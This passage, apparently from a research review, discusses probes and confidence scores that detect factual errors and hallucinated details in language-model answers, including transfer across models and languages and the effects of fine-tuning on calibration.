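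This result is much better than most probes achieved on new datasets. The detector had about 80,000 training examples and could draw on all of Qwen3-8B's stored knowledge. TriviaQA is also a fairly easy test, because Qwen3-8B can answer many of its factual questions. Xiao and colleagues obtained similar results on writing database queries, but they trained new detectors for that task, so it doesn't test transfer. Training one detector on both MMLU and TriviaQA raised AUROC on each by 0.005 to 0.011, but they did not test it on a third dataset.

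### Invented details in other models' text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted known errors into text, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

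The probe scores each token from the activations of a late layer, and each detail gets the highest score among its tokens. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters to the layers below the probe, but these also change the model's output. With unrestricted adapters, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a penalty on changes to the output, accuracy was 71.2%, and the penalty lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

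Obeso and colleagues tested transfer across five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. They trained a probe with adapters for each model on that model's own text, then applied each probe to text from all five. Checking another model's text this way requires an extra run of the probe's own model on that text, but no change to the model that generated it.

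In the resulting grid of 25 combinations, a probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. The probes for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral scored 0.873, 0.895 and 0.889 on their own models' text. A Mistral probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B's text did about as well as one trained on Mistral's. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* also reports probes that generalise to other models' outputs.

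### General features or fact-checking

Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model. In support of this, the adapter probes for the two Llama models detected wrong answers to mathematics problems with AUROCs of 0.885 and 0.875, although their training data contained none. On TriviaQA, simpler probes trained only on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. Transfer from TriviaQA to long answers was worse, with a gap of about 0.10.

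A rival explanation is that the model reading the text checks it against information learned in training. Two patterns in the grid fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, and all the probes did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may not have learned enough to verify what a larger one writes. They also note that larger models had more adapter weights, which may explain part of the first pattern.

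Xiao and colleagues' results for three sizes of Gemma 3 support the same conclusion. After training, the 27-billion-parameter model correctly judged 83% of the 4-billion model's answers, while the 4-billion model correctly judged only 69% of its own. The 4-billion model correctly judged 79.4% of the 27-billion model's answers, only slightly more than the 78.8% it would have achieved by calling every answer correct.

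The difference matters when a stronger model replaces the one being monitored. A detector that relies on fact-checking will miss errors about facts its own model hasn't learned, but one that relies on general features should still catch them.

An experiment could test whether the probe relies on fact-checking by the reading model or on general features of the writing. Researchers could train only the writing model on invented biographies, repeating some often enough for it to learn them and mentioning others once, and then ask it about both. None of the names and dates would be in the reading model's training data, so fact-checking would give an AUROC near 0.5, while general features of the writing would give a higher one. The right and wrong answers should come from equally difficult questions, because Xiao and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.781 from the question alone. A probe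 on the writing model's own activations would show whether they contain information that the text doesn't.

### From French to five other languages

A detector may also have to work in a language missing from its training data. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained linear probes on a model's answers to French questions and applied them to five other languages without refitting. The questions were translations of one another, so only the language changed. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers, and their grades matched those of native speakers on 90% of a sample.

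The probe takes a weighted average of all the layers' activations at the end of the answer. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions. "Own" means a probe trained on the language in that row.

| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
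| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The French probe ranked Spanish and Russian answers about as well as probes trained on those languages, but it did much worse on Japanese. On the second dataset, an open-ended version of MMLU, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.75 in all five new languages, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 for probes trained on each language.

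Calibration was worse. In four of the five new languages, the French probe's ECE was higher than the model's accuracy, which is the ECE it would have had if it had assigned zero confidence to every answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's ECE on Spanish MKQA was 0.54, although its AUROC was still 0.77. Llama answered 24% of those questions correctly, so the probe's average confidence must have been close to 0.78.

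Kyriakou and colleagues conclude from all pairs of the six languages that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance, while calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. The French results fit these conclusions only loosely. Russian did better than English on MKQA. Qwen was equally accurate in Spanish and French, yet the ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20.

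A score that needs no training sometimes ranked answers better than a trained probe. On Japanese MKQA questions, the average token probability of Qwen's answer had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the French probe. But the token probability was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56.

### When fine-tuning changes the model

Developers also update the models that detectors monitor. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changes 12 confidence scores. The tests covered six models and three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD questions and arithmetic problems. None of the scores was trained on labelled errors, so the study doesn't test trained detectors directly.

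The paper describes its results as changes in calibration, but its measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are removed. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

The paper reports that fine-tuning made 112 of the 216 combinations worse and 104 better. This count is misleading, because some of the scores rise with confidence and others rise with uncertainty, and the paper doesn't reverse the second kind. The same improvement can therefore count as a gain under one score and a loss under another. On SQuAD, for example, the ratio for BART, a small older model, rose by 0.626 with average token probability and fell by 0.638 with average token entropy, although both changes mean the ranking improved.

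After fine-tuning, ranking by average token probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on SQuAD. It got worse in the other five, four of them on arithmetic. Part of the change occurred because some models were not giving proper answers to the task before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also tended to raise token probabilities whether or not the answers improved. Between the first pass through the training data and the end of training, confidence rose while quality fell more often than the reverse in 13 of the 18 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, confidence rose while quality fell in 51% of cases, and the reverse happened in 12%. The paper suggests that training makes outputs similar to the training examples more probable, even when they are wrong.

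An old threshold can therefore fail even if the ranking has improved. Suppose a system accepts answers with an average token probability above 0.8, and fine-tuning raises a group of answers from 0.7 to 0.85 without making them more accurate. The system will now accept these answers, which it used to reject. A recalibration function fitted before fine-tuning would likewise overestimate their accuracy.

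Fine-tuning is a further problem for probes because it can change the activations they use as input. A detector that uses only text avoids this problem, and Xiao and colleagues' results on unseen models suggest that it can still work when the model changes. But if it works by fact-checking, it may lose accuracy when the updated model has more knowledge than the detector.

After a model is updated, developers should therefore grade a few hundred of its new answers and measure the detector's AUROC on them. If the AUROC is still high enough, they only need to refit the recalibration function and the threshold. Otherwise, they must retrain the detector. They can reuse the old questions and reference answers, but not the old grades, because the update may have changed which questions the model answers correctly.
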